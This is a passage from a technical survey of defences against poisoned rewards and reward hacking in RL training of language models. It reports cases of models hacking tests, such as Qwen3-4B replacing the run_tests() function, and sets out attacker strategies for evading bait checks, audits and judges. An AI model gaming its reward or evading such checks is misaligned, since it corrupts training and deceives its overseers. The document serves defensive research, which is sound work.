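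The rule with k = 3 can never flag anything within a GRPO group of eight, since 8/10 is less than one. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight answers, however extreme the reward. An extreme reward can still do harm by shrinking the differences between the other answers' advantages. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and an attacker changes the reward of one wrong answer to 1,000. That answer gets an advantage of about 2.65, and the other seven all get about −0.38. The correct answers' lead over the remaining wrong ones shrinks from 2.31 to 0.003, so the model learns almost nothing about which of those seven were right. A range check like INTELLECT-2's would stop this, but a check on the advantages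 would find nothing unusual.

Masking is a problem when a gate compares rollouts with the mean and standard deviation of their own batch, which poisoned scores can inflate. The gate can use the mean and standard deviation of the clean reference instead. It can also test the spread of the whole batch. Suppose poisoning raises the scores of 10% of the rollouts by three clean standard deviations. On average, these scores are only about two of the batch's standard deviations above its mean, so a three-standard-deviation rule misses most of them. But the variance of the batch rises by 81%, compared with a normal fluctuation of around 4% for 1,024 independent, normally distributed scores. The gate can reject the batch because of this increase without identifying the poisoned rollouts.

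Some robust statistics, such as the median and the median absolute deviation, avoid the problem without a clean reference. They stay close to their clean values as long as outliers make up well under half of the data. They suit continuous scores better than rewards with few possible values, because if more than half the rewards are identical, the median absolute deviation is zero and any different reward counts as an outlier.

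### Why reward summaries miss changes to the update

A gate should react to reward changes that affect what the model learns. With GRPO, these often differ from the changes that stand out in a summary of the rewards.

If every reward in a group rises by a constant b, the group's mean also rises by b, and the subtraction in the advantage formula cancels it. If every reward is multiplied by a positive number a, the standard deviation grows by the same factor and the division cancels that too. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the proof in one line:

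((aR + b) − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that these three methods treat the standard deviation differently but share the subtraction of the mean, so a constant shift drops out of all three.

If a software fault adds 0.1 to every reward, the average of the 1,024 rewards rises by 6.4 standard errors. A gate on the mean then skips the batch, although the update would have been exactly the same as with clean rewards.

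Swapping the logged rewards of a correct answer and a wrong answer in the same group leaves the group's mean, spread and success rate unchanged, but it makes the update discourage the correct answer and encourage the wrong one. A test that uses only the reward values and their frequencies will miss the swap, even if it checks each group separately.

Here are some changes to a group of eight answers and their effects. In the first three rows, two of the answers are correct.

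| Change to the logged rewards | Change in the group's mean reward | Effect on the GRPO update |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every reward | +1 | None |
| Double every reward | +0.25 | None |
| Exchange the rewards of one correct and one wrong answer | 0 | The correct answer falls from +1.73 to −0.58; the wrong one rises from −0.58 to +1.73 |
| Log 0.001 instead of 0 for one answer, when all eight are wrong | +0.000125 | That answer rises from 0 to +2.65 |

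The last row results from dividing by the standard deviation, provided the tiny constant in the formula is much smaller than the spread of the rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on recommendation systems, shows that a slight difference in an otherwise equal group produces the same advantage as a full success among failures. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) measured this in GRPO-trained agents, where the normalisation stretched a small auxiliary reward into advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. They can exceed 2.65 because that system compares up to 200 steps at once. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or not dividing at all, removes this amplification but does not prevent the harm from an exchange.

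Summaries of the advantages are even less informative than summaries of the rewards. As *ViRA* (2026) notes, the advantages in a GRPO group always average 0, and their squares average exactly 1 whenever the group's rewards are unequal. A gate that monitors the mean and variance of the advantages could therefore measure only how many groups had equal rewards.

### Looking for a common direction in the gradients

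A test can detect rewards swapped between outputs only if it connects each reward with the output that received it. The gradient makes this connection because each rollout contributes its advantage multiplied by its own ∇ log π.

The best-known gradient filter, SEVER, comes from supervised learning. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) argues that bad data can distort a model substantially only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. The filter therefore trains the model, finds the direction in which the data points' gradients vary most, removes the points that lie furthest along it, and repeats. If the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, and a share ε of the data is bad, the filter ends with at least 90% probability at a point where the true gradient is within order σ√ε of zero. This bound does not grow with the number of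 parameters, which is unusual for outlier tests and important for large models.

In a spam-filtering task with 1% planted outliers, the error rate with SEVER was at most 7.34% across 96 versions of the attack. Simpler defences, such as removing points with a large loss or a large gradient, had worst-case error rates between 13.4% and 20.5%. Without outliers, the error rate was 3%. In separate regression experiments, most of the simpler defences did worse than no defence, because they removed mainly good data and so gave the outliers more influence.

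With 3% outliers in the spam task, SEVER's error reached 13.5% on some attacks. The model at first classified a few of the outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter missed them until it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error on these attacks to 7.4% or less. A gate that runs only one calculation on a batch may therefore underestimate the amount of poison in it.

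### Filtered Policy Gradient

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) brought SEVER into reinforcement learning. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the learning algorithm, sees everything that happens, and can change both the rewards and the next states in a fraction ε of episodes. This attacker is stronger than one who can only overwrite rewards.

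They start from the natural policy gradient. This method fits a linear regression that predicts the long-run return of each sampled action from a list of features, then moves the policy's parameters in the direction of the fitted coefficients. False rewards enter through the regression, so Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) protects that step:

1. Run the current policy and record, for each episode, the features of a sampled action and the return that followed.
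2. Fit the regression to all the records.
3. Compute the gradient of each record's squared prediction error and subtract the average gradient.
4. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most.
5. Score each record by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
6. If the average score is below a limit set in advance, accept the regression and go to step 8.
7. Otherwise, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every record at or above it, and repeat from step 2 with the remaining records.
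8. Update the policy with the accepted coefficients.

The limit in step 6 doesn't depend on the current batch, which reduces masking. A large group of similar outliers raises the average score but not the limit it is compared with.

The theory bounds the gap between the learned policy's expected return and that of the best policy:

| Setting | Gap to the best policy |
|---|---|
| Any algorithm, even with unlimited data | Cannot be guaranteed below order ε |
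| Plain natural policy gradient, false rewards between 0 and 1 | At most order √ε |
| FPG, false rewards of any size | At most order ε^(1/4) |

The lower limit exists because an attacker can make two different environments produce the same data, and no policy is good in both. No filter that uses only the data can remove this limit.

The middle row is perhaps the most useful result for language models. The plain method already tolerates false rewards that stay within the normal range, and a simple range check can ensure that they do. FPG's extra guarantee covers enormous false rewards, which the range check would reject anyway. The proofs do not apply directly to GRPO because they assume that a linear function of the features predicts returns and that the learner starts from sufficiently varied situations. The bounds also grow with the square root of the number of available actions, and a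 language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Finally, the bounds concern average return. Even a bound of order ε would permit a backdoor that ruins the answers on 2% of prompts, because it reduces the average reward by at most two percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version for neural networks on six simulated robot tasks. The attacker reversed the rewards in 1% of the episodes and multiplied them by a factor between 1 and 64, choosing the most damaging factor against each learner. TRPO, the standard algorithm that the filtered version builds on, failed on every task under this attack, while the filtered version performed about as well as TRPO did without an attack. In a demonstration with a factor of 100, a simulated cheetah learned to run backwards with TRPO but forwards with the filtered version.

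On the hardest task, the filter caught a larger share of the poisoned episodes when the false rewards were larger. TRPO tolerated factors of 1, 2 and 4 without a filter, so the corruptions that were hardest to detect also did little harm. This is reassuring if the attacker wants to lower overall performance, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who concentrates false rewards of normal size on a few prompts, because the experiments did not test that attack.

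Computation and memory are further obstacles, because the filter needs a separate gradient for each record. For 1,024 rollouts and a model with eight billion parameters, storing the gradients at two bytes per number would take about 16 terabytes. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reduces the work by using only selected layers and randomly projecting their gradients onto a much shorter vector. Selecting layers made the method 3.6 times faster than using all parameters and improved detection. These fingerprints measure how the model would change to make an answer more likely, and they are calculated without the logged reward. They can separate hacked answers from honest ones, but flipping the reward of an ordinary answer doesn't change its fingerprint. A test for poisoning would have to multiply each fingerprint by the rollout's advantage.

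Clean gradients may also violate SEVER's main assumption. Diakonikolas and colleagues observe that real data often have a few directions of very large variation. In a batch of mathematics and coding prompts, the direction of greatest variation might separate the two subjects, and the filter could then discard the rarer one. False rewards scattered at random are hard to detect because their gradients share no common direction.

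### Filtering a batch and skipping it

FPG is a sample filter, which drops suspicious records and trains on the rest. A batch gate could compute the same average score in step 6 and skip the update if the score is too high. But the evidence for FPG does not show that skipping updates would work as well, because Zhang's learner kept updating throughout.

Gating batches and filtering rollouts differ most when the poison is spread thinly. If an attacker corrupts 1% of all rollouts at random, a batch of 1,024 contains about ten false rewards on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 30,000. A perfect gate would skip almost every batch and training would stop, which may be all the attacker wanted, whereas a perfect filter would remove only the corrupted 1% of rollouts.

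A gate handles poison concentrated in a few batches better than a filter does. FPG's guarantee for a single update holds only while the poisoned share of that batch stays below a fixed limit. If most of a batch is poisoned, the filter may treat the unpoisoned rollouts as outliers and remove them. A gate that compares the batch with a clean reference can still reject it, losing only one update. A pipeline can combine the two by filtering when the test would remove a small share of the rollouts and skipping the batch when it would remove more. It can also send a sample of the removed rollouts to a trusted verifier for re-grading.

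## Tests that check rewards against outside evidence

Neither reward summaries nor gradient tests reliably find false rewards of ordinary size. To find them, a gate needs evidence that the attacker did not write. It can plant answers whose correct grade is already known, or regrade some of the rollouts with a better verifier. It can also have a second grader score every rollout, or train a copy of the model on the data and test what it learned.

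### Planting answers with a known grade

Some companies sell reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the prompts and the reward function, and the provider generates the answers and trains the model, so the provider has no control over the rewards. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) acted as a malicious customer of one such service, Tinker, and trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B with a reward function that favoured harmful answers. A language model rated the model's answers to HarmBench, a standard set of dangerous requests, and the average harm score rose from 0.25 to 79.20 after training. They estimated that such an attack could cost as little as $20.

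Their defence tests the reward function with answers that an honest one should not prefer. Before training starts, the provider prepares a second model that complies with harmful requests. Each prompt then goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers (24 in the experiments).
2. The provider replaces six of them with bait, meaning answers from the second model.
3. The customer's reward function scores all 24 answers. Only the provider knows which six are bait.
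4. The provider computes the reward divergence, δ = mean(rewards of the bait) − mean(rewards of the policy's answers).
5. If δ is zero or more, the provider flags the group and reverses the sign of every reward in it. If δ is negative, the rewards stay as they are.
6. The update uses only the policy's own answers.

Bait therefore penalises groups and never skips a batch. The reversed rewards push the model away from the answers the customer wanted. Skipping the flagged groups would only stop the model from learning those answers. The experiments did not measure how well skipping would work.

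In the main experiments, 20% of the prompts came from a harmful set and the rest from an ordinary task. The ordinary tasks were an arithmetic card game (EZPoints), household chores described in text (AlfWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

| Ordinary task | Harm score without defence | Harm score with Bait | Task accuracy without defence | Task accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
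| AlfWorld | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| WebShop | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

The card-game model had a harm score of 6.75 before the attack, so the defence prevented nearly all the damage to it. The other two results are less certain because each is an average of three runs that differed widely (±11.5 for AlfWorld and ±14.0 for WebShop). Running the second model added 3.8% to the training time and 46.7% to the memory needed on each GPU.

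The test missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups. It also flagged as many as 75% of the harmless groups at the start of training, although this share fell later. Early on, the policy solves almost none of the tasks, so its answers and the bait all earn 0. The divergence is then zero, which the rule counts as a flag. Huang and colleagues explain that the model still learns the ordinary task because the advantages in these groups are all zero, whether or not the sign is reversed. Once the policy begins to succeed, its answers outscore the bait and the flags stop. With rewards of 0 or 1, a single success among the policy's 18 answers is enough to avoid a flag if all the bait fails.

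This explanation would not hold for a gate that skips whole batches. If 75% of the groups in a batch are flagged because every attempt at them failed, the policy can learn only from the remaining groups at that stage, and the gate would discard those too. Such a gate should exclude groups whose rewards are all equal before it counts flags.

Huang and colleagues also tested a customer who knows about the bait. Under a harmful reward function, most bait answers score between 6 and 10, while most of the policy's answers score between 0 and 2, so the customer can guess which answers are bait and set the highest rewards in each group to 0. Zeroing the top quarter of the rewards raised the share of missed groups from about 5% to about 30%. With six bait answers per group, this didn't help the attack. The harm score was 6.2, compared with 6.9 for the plain attack, because the customer had also zeroed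 the policy's most harmful answers, which he wanted to reinforce. With only one bait answer per group, zeroing raised the harm score from 6.1 to 13.7.

Another way to evade the test is to mix reward functions. The customer applies the harmful function with probability p and otherwise gives random rewards. If the harmful function alone produces an average divergence of β, the mixture produces pβ. Huang and colleagues prove that the chance of missing a harmful group is at most

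2 · exp( −min(ε, G − ε) · (pβ)² / (2C²) )

where G is the group size, ε the number of bait answers and C the largest possible reward. Lowering p raises this limit, so the customer can hide better. It also weakens the attack, because random rewards do not favour harmful answers. They expect some intermediate p to suit the attacker best, but they did not run the attack.

The guarantee is weak at the default settings. With six bait answers, the limit on the miss rate exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, when pβ is below 0.48C. A customer whose reward function separates bait from ordinary answers by 60% of the scale could reach that point by randomising about a fifth of the rewards, and most of the harmful signal would remain. The true miss rate may be far below the limit, but only an experiment could show that.

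A developer worried about poisoned rewards in mathematics or coding could plant wrong answers in the same way. They could also plant right answers, since an attacker may mark good answers down. The planted answers would have to resemble the policy's own, or a compromised grader could treat them differently. They would also have to cover the prompts the attacker targets. Bait was used against a customer whose reward function was hostile on every harmful prompt, but an intruder may falsify rewards on only a few chosen prompts. A gate that tests planted answers only to other prompts would miss the attack.

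### Re-grading a sample with a better verifier

Re-grading tests real rollouts, so it needs no planted answers. It does need a verifier that the attacker does not control and that makes few mistakes, such as a complete test suite or a human expert. These are usually too slow or expensive to use on every rollout. If a share q of the logged rewards is false and the gate re-grades m rollouts chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false reward is approximately

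1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

| Share of false rewards | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

As long as the gate picks its sample after the attacker has changed the rewards, the chance of detection depends on how many rewards are false but not on how they are arranged. Swapping rewards within a group or concentrating the false ones on a few prompts does not lower this chance, so the attacker can reduce it only by changing fewer rewards.

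If the strong verifier is reliable, one confirmed false reward is reason enough to skip the batch. In the earlier example, with batches of 1,024 rollouts and 1% false rewards, 50 checks per batch raise the first alarm after 2.5 batches on average, compared with about 24 for the cumulative-sum test on average rewards. But a gate that skips only the batches in which it finds a false reward still lets through 61% of the poisoned ones. After the first confirmed false reward, the developer should therefore pause training and look for the source, or at least check many more rollouts in later batches.

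Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to allocate a limited number of such checks to stop a policy from reward hacking. Their method corrects the rewards and keeps training, so, like Bait, it does not skip batches.

In their setup a cheap verifier gives a reward of a to answers that pass and b to well-formed answers that fail. The strong verifier re-checks only passes. The audit probability π is the chance that it re-checks a given pass, and a hack that it catches gets a corrected reward c instead of a. The obvious choice for c is b, the reward of an ordinary failure. Li and colleagues prefer

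c = 2b − a

which is as far below b as a is above it. In their programming environment, built on LeetCode problems, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, so a caught hack gets −2.5. The difference shows in a group with four hacks and twelve failures, if the strong verifier checks all four:

| Reward for each hack | Advantage of the hacks | Advantage of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
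| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation. Giving the hacks the reward of a failure removes the whole group from the update. The lower reward reverses the update exactly, so it can offset hacks elsewhere in the batch that the strong verifier did not check.

The choice of which passes to check would matter less if GRPO only subtracted the group's mean, because the expected update would depend on the audit only through π(c − a) for each hack. A trainer could check each pass with a probability of 28% and divide the correction by 0.28 whenever it caught a hack, which would give the same update on average as checking everything. In the second environment, a number puzzle called Countdown-Code, a caught hack would get a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8.

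Dividing by the standard deviation spoils this method, because it caps the advantage of even the most extreme reward. As the correction grows, every other answer in a group of K, including hacks that escaped the check, approaches an advantage of +1/√K. For a group of four hacks and four failures, Li and colleagues added up the hacks' advantages and divided by the group size. The result was +0.468 without audits and −0.468 when the strong verifier checked everything. With enlarged corrections it averaged +0.016, so the audits cancelled the encouragement to hack but hardly discouraged hacking.

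The division also makes some hacks far more influential than others. If k of the K answers in a group pass and the rest fail, each pass has the advantage

√( (K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk) )

In a group of 16 answers, each passing answer gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if twelve do. Exposing a hack that is the only pass therefore prevents the most damage. The paper's method, low-pass budgeted audits, checks whole groups in order of pass count, starting with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. Li and colleagues prove that this leaves the hacks with the smallest total advantage of any method that checks whole groups, chooses them by pass count and uses a fixed correction, provided that the value of a check does not rise with the pass count.

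The test used a model with four billion parameters that was already hacking in 24.2% of its LeetCode rollouts. Training continued for 40 steps, with enough checks to cover a third of the passes. Each method that used audits had three runs.

| Passes that the strong verifier checked | Share of hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53.40% |
| Single passes at random | 45.62% to 55.78% |
| Whole groups at random | 36.33% to 51.68% |
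| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many checks as either random method, because the budget was a share of the passes, which became rarer as hacking disappeared. The corrected reward mattered just as much. When the strong verifier checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, giving caught hacks a reward of 0.5 left hacking at 46.37%, while a reward of −2.5 left it at 0.04%. A budget of 20% of the passes still suppressed hacking, but with a budget of 10%, hacking stayed above 40%.

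In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues also tried the enlarged corrections without dividing by the standard deviation. These suppressed hacking too, but the models' solve rate on held-out problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than with low-pass audits. The enlarged corrections were right on average, and checking every pass did about as well as low-pass audits, so the harm apparently came from the corrections' random variation from batch to batch.

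The reasoning about pass counts should also apply to poisoned rewards, because low-pass audits start with the groups where a false 1 does the most damage. An attacker who knows the rule could place false 1s in groups with many passes. Each would do less damage (in a group with twelve passes, about a seventh of what it would do as the only pass), but the audit might never reach it. The attacker could also mark correct answers as failures, which the strong verifier never re-checks in this scheme. A gate against poisoning should therefore reserve part of its budget for rollouts picked at random from the whole batch, whatever their reward.

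All of this assumes the strong verifier is right. Li and colleagues point out that if it has blind spots, training would push the policy towards them. They tested only small models and short training runs, and their strong verifiers in fact took few resources to run.

### Requiring two graders to agree

A second grader can be useful even if it is no better than the verifier, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts a share p of wrong answers and the second grader accepts a share q. If their mistakes are independent, both accept a wrong answer with probability pq. For example, if each accepts 10% of wrong answers, both accept the same wrong answer 1% of the time.

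Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a student project for a Stanford course, tested this idea with a language model as the second grader. An answer counts as a success only if both graders accept it. They describe the share of wrong answers that still get through as

p_eff = ρp + (1 − ρ)pq

where ρ measures how far the two graders' mistakes coincide. At ρ = 0 the mistakes are independent, and at ρ = 1 the judge repeats every mistake of the verifier and adds nothing. With p and q both at 10%, a ρ of 0.5 already lets through 5.5% of wrong answers instead of 1%.

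Budianu and Bejar studied MaxRL, a training method that gives each success in a group the advantage (N − K)/K, where N is the group size and K is the number of successes. If the only success among 16 answers is false, it gets an advantage of +15, compared with 3.87 under the GRPO formula, so false successes are unusually harmful to MaxRL. They took recorded answers to 50 arithmetic puzzles, flipped 10% of the grades at random, and calculated how much of the update's weight would go to false successes.

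| Second grader | Update weight on false successes | Unsolved prompts with at least one false success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 80% |
| Simulated judge, 10% independent errors | 4.0% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.4% | 31% |

The real judge did worse than the simulated one because it accepted 25.5% of the wrong answers. It also rejected about 6% of the right ones. In a separate simulation of a simple bandit problem with 10% of rewards flipped, the agreement rule raised the success rate from 45.5% to 59.1% when the errors were independent. It made no difference when the errors coincided completely. With clean rewards, the rule lowered the success rate from 66.5% to 64.1%. Budianu and Bejar did not use the agreement rule while training a language model, so the evidence is preliminary.

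They also flipped the grades at random, so the false grades were independent of the judge's mistakes. An attacker can choose which grades to falsify. If he controls the verifier and marks wrong answers as correct without regard to the judge, a judge like theirs would reject about three quarters of them. If he can run the same judge, he can mark as correct only the wrong answers that it accepts, and the rule will stop none of them. The developer therefore has to keep the choice of judge secret or change it from time to time. Budianu and Bejar warn against using a judge from the same model family as the policy, since it may fail on the same inputs as the verifier.

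Requiring graders to agree gives no protection against false failures. A single rejection logs a 0, so an attacker who marks correct answers as wrong succeeds every time. Adding graders also makes it more likely that one will reject a correct answer by mistake.

A batch gate can instead count the answers that the verifier accepts and the judge rejects, without changing any rewards. Suppose a clean batch of 1,024 rollouts has 512 correct answers, all of which the verifier accepts. A judge that rejects 6% of correct answers will disagree with about 31 of these grades, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The gate could skip batches with 47 or more disagreements, about three standard deviations above the average. If the judge also accepts a quarter of wrong answers, each false 1 adds about 0.75 disagreements, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent of the attacker's choices. The gate would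 then have an even chance of catching a batch with about 22 false 1s, or 2% of its rollouts. With 5% false 1s it would catch nearly every batch, whereas the test on the average reward caught 58%. This comparison favours the judge somewhat, because it ignores any correlation between the judge's mistakes on answers to the same prompt. Also counting answers that the verifier rejects and the judge accepts would reveal false failures, but the normal level of disagreement would be much higher because the judge accepts so many wrong answers.

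### Forecasting what the data would teach

Forecasting tests data by their effect on the learner. The idea comes from spam filtering. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker could make the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. One of the paper's defences, Reject On Negative Impact, trains the filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on mail whose correct labels are known, and keeps the message out of training if it makes the filter much worse.

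They found that this prevented some attacks. They also described focused attacks, which make the filter block particular emails the attacker knows something about, such as a competitor's offer. A focused attack may hardly affect the filter's accuracy on other mail, so a test on a general collection of messages could easily miss it.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply a similar test to reinforcement learning. Their learner stores its experience as transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and trains repeatedly on samples from this store. The gate decides whether a new transition may enter. It relies on two models that start from hack-free data: a reward model, which predicts the reward of each action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward that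 will follow. For each new transition the procedure is:

1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, accept the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the learner. Train both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. Run both trained copies from the same starting states and score their behaviour with the reward model and the value function, which stay fixed during the test.
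4. Accept the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, discard it and restart the episode.

The score of a run of n steps is

Ĝ = Σ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q̂(sₙ, aₙ)

where the sum covers steps 0 to n − 1, R̂ is the reward model, Q̂ the value function and γ the discount factor. The suspicious reward itself does not appear in the score. It affects the result only through what the first copy learned from it. In the standard settings for the small simulated worlds, each copy trained for 5,000 updates and the gate scored 20 runs of 30 steps.

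Tests of the method covered seven tasks, four in grid worlds and three with simulated robots. Each task had a flaw that let the learner earn rewards without doing what the designer intended.

| Task | Source of the misleading reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5 to a learner that moves the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing while the supervisor is away |
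| Tomato Watering | Stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Holding a robot arm in one small region pays +50 |
| Ant | Hard contact with the ground at speed triggers a faulty sensor and pays a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Running with the front of the body too low does the same |

On all seven, the gated learner performed about as well as a learner trained on the intended reward, while the ordinary learner exploited the flaw. To do this in Tomato Watering, the gated learner needed a simulator that tracks which tomatoes are really wet.

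Opryshko and colleagues also ran an experiment without the gate. They froze the reward model after its initial training, trained the learner on the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards, and accepted every transition. This simpler method matched the learner with the intended reward on five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs ended below the worst run with the intended reward. It also did poorly in Tomato Watering, although comparing it with the gated learner there is unfair because the gate used a special simulator. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model. Much of the protection therefore came from a reward model trained on clean data, and the gate made a clear difference mainly where that model was wrong. Without any initial clean data, the gated learner did no better than the ordinary learner.

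A version of the gate that uses less compute compared the policy before and after a single update, and it did not reliably prevent hacking. One update hardly changes the policy's behaviour, so the policy scores about the same before and after. The behaviour changes only after the value function has begun to assign the hack a higher value. By then, the value function and the reward model have both learned from the hacking rewards and score the hack highly. Longer forecasts give the effect time to appear while the models that score it stay fixed.

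This result applies to gates that undo a bad trial step, such as Or's, which tests one optimiser step on held-out examples. If those examples have trusted grades, poisoned data cannot corrupt the test, which removes one of the two causes of failure. The gate can still fail because a single batch of mildly poisoned rewards may change the model too little to measure. Even a clear change takes many samples to detect. To measure a success rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point, the gate needs 2,500 graded answers from each copy of the model.

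In early versions, Opryshko and colleagues made another mistake that would be easy to repeat in a batch gate. They trained only one copy of the policy, with the new transition, and compared it with the current policy. The copy sometimes scored better only because it had trained for longer, and the gate accepted the hack. A fair comparison needs a second copy that gets the same amount of training on already trusted data.

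They also prove that if the score is always within ε of the true return, the gate rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. Each accepted transition can still lower the true return by up to 2ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee would cover the earlier example of a backdoor on 2% of prompts only if ε were below 0.01 and the test prompts included the trigger.

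Forecasting made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, even though the gate ran it only when a reward looked unusual. It could be too slow for large language models. Fanucci and El Hassani's run took 68 minutes per step, so forecasting ten steps for each of two copies would take almost 23 hours. A more realistic design would run faster tests on every batch, such as random re-grading or a count of disagreements, and forecast only when the results look suspicious.

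## Experiments on dropping or penalising flagged data

No published experiment appears to have tested a batch gate directly against poisoned rewards. Such an experiment would falsify logged rewards, skip every batch that fails a test, and compare the final model with one trained on the same falsified rewards without a gate and one trained on clean rewards. The evidence on containment comes from experiments that dropped or penalised single rollouts, removed prompts before training, or gated something other than the reward.

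One reason for the gap may be the view, held by Sanderson and colleagues, that rule-based rewards leave an attacker no labels to poison. Earlier work also took a different approach to reward poisoning. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the learner accepts the poisoned rewards and looks for a policy that does well under the true ones, assuming that the attacker changed as little as possible. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) lists detection schemes alongside such robust training. *When to Stop Reusing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate on gradients for training with verifiable rewards, but uses it to decide when to stop reusing old rollouts.

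The closest experiment is a toy simulation in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026). The method adds a bonus that favours behaviour typical of the top quarter of trajectories, and a gate uses each batch of 256 to decide whether to apply it. With a correct ranking, the policy reached a success rate of 98.3% after 20 updates, compared with 85.8% without the bonus, and the gate preserved the whole gain. When the ranking was fully reversed, the gate always blocked the bonus, and the results matched training without it. Partial corruption was harder to handle. With half the ranking corrupted, the bonus should have had no effect on average, but chance differences within a batch still gave it one.

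This policy had a single parameter. The corruption affected only the bonus, so the policy still learned from the true reward when the gate closed. In contrast, a gate that skips a batch of poisoned rewards leaves the model nothing to learn from in that batch.

A direct test should also include attackers who react to the learner's progress. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) models such an attack on the controller of a wireless network. The attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the learner's recent average reward is high. A gate that monitors average rewards might not distinguish this attack from a learner that has stopped improving.

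### Dropping and penalising hacks in a coding task

In December 2025, Wong and colleagues compared dropping flagged rollouts with penalising them. They trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode programming problems. The pipeline graded each solution by calling the function run_tests(), and a flaw let the model replace this function with its own. A correct solution earned 3 points and correct formatting another 0.5, so the pipeline scored a successful hack at 3.5 and an ordinary failure at 0.5. Each batch contained 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, and training ran for 200 steps.

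Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When trained without a defence, it discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps and eventually hacked in about 79% of its answers to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also replaced the test function.

Wong and colleagues tested two ways of handling flagged rollouts. Screening excluded them from the gradient, while the penalty subtracted 3 points from their reward, which gave a detected hack the same reward as an ordinary failure. They tried both with four detectors: an exact check against the full tests, the same check with verdicts flipped at random, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. They ran each setup three times.

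| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with the penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 80% (penalty runs) | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Language-model judge | About 50% | Hacking suppressed | Two of three runs learned to hack |

Hacking rates differed widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40% to 60%. For example, when the exact check was degraded to 90% accuracy, hacking under the penalty averaged 15% because one of the three runs learned to hack. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. With three runs per setup, the ranking of the two responses is plausible but the exact rates are uncertain.

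The judge's results also show that overall accuracy is a poor measure of protection against hacks. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught about 85% to 95% of the hacks, and most of its mistakes were false alarms.

With the exact check, screening and the penalty both produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Less accurate monitors reduced performance, especially with the penalty. When the monitors were equally accurate, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems than models trained with the penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

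Screening let a little hacking through even when the monitor made no mistakes. It removed every successful hack but kept correct solutions that also replaced the test function, and this related behaviour continued to spread. Dropping a rollout does not discourage similar behaviour in the rest of the batch, and skipping a batch has the same limitation.

The run in which the penalty failed illustrates a different problem. With a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 3.5 otherwise, an average of 0.8. That is still more than the 0.5 for an ordinary failure, so training encourages hacking on problems the model can't solve. If the monitor catches a share c of the hacks and subtracts P points from each, a hack earns 3.5 − cP on average. This falls below 0.5 only if

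P > 3/c

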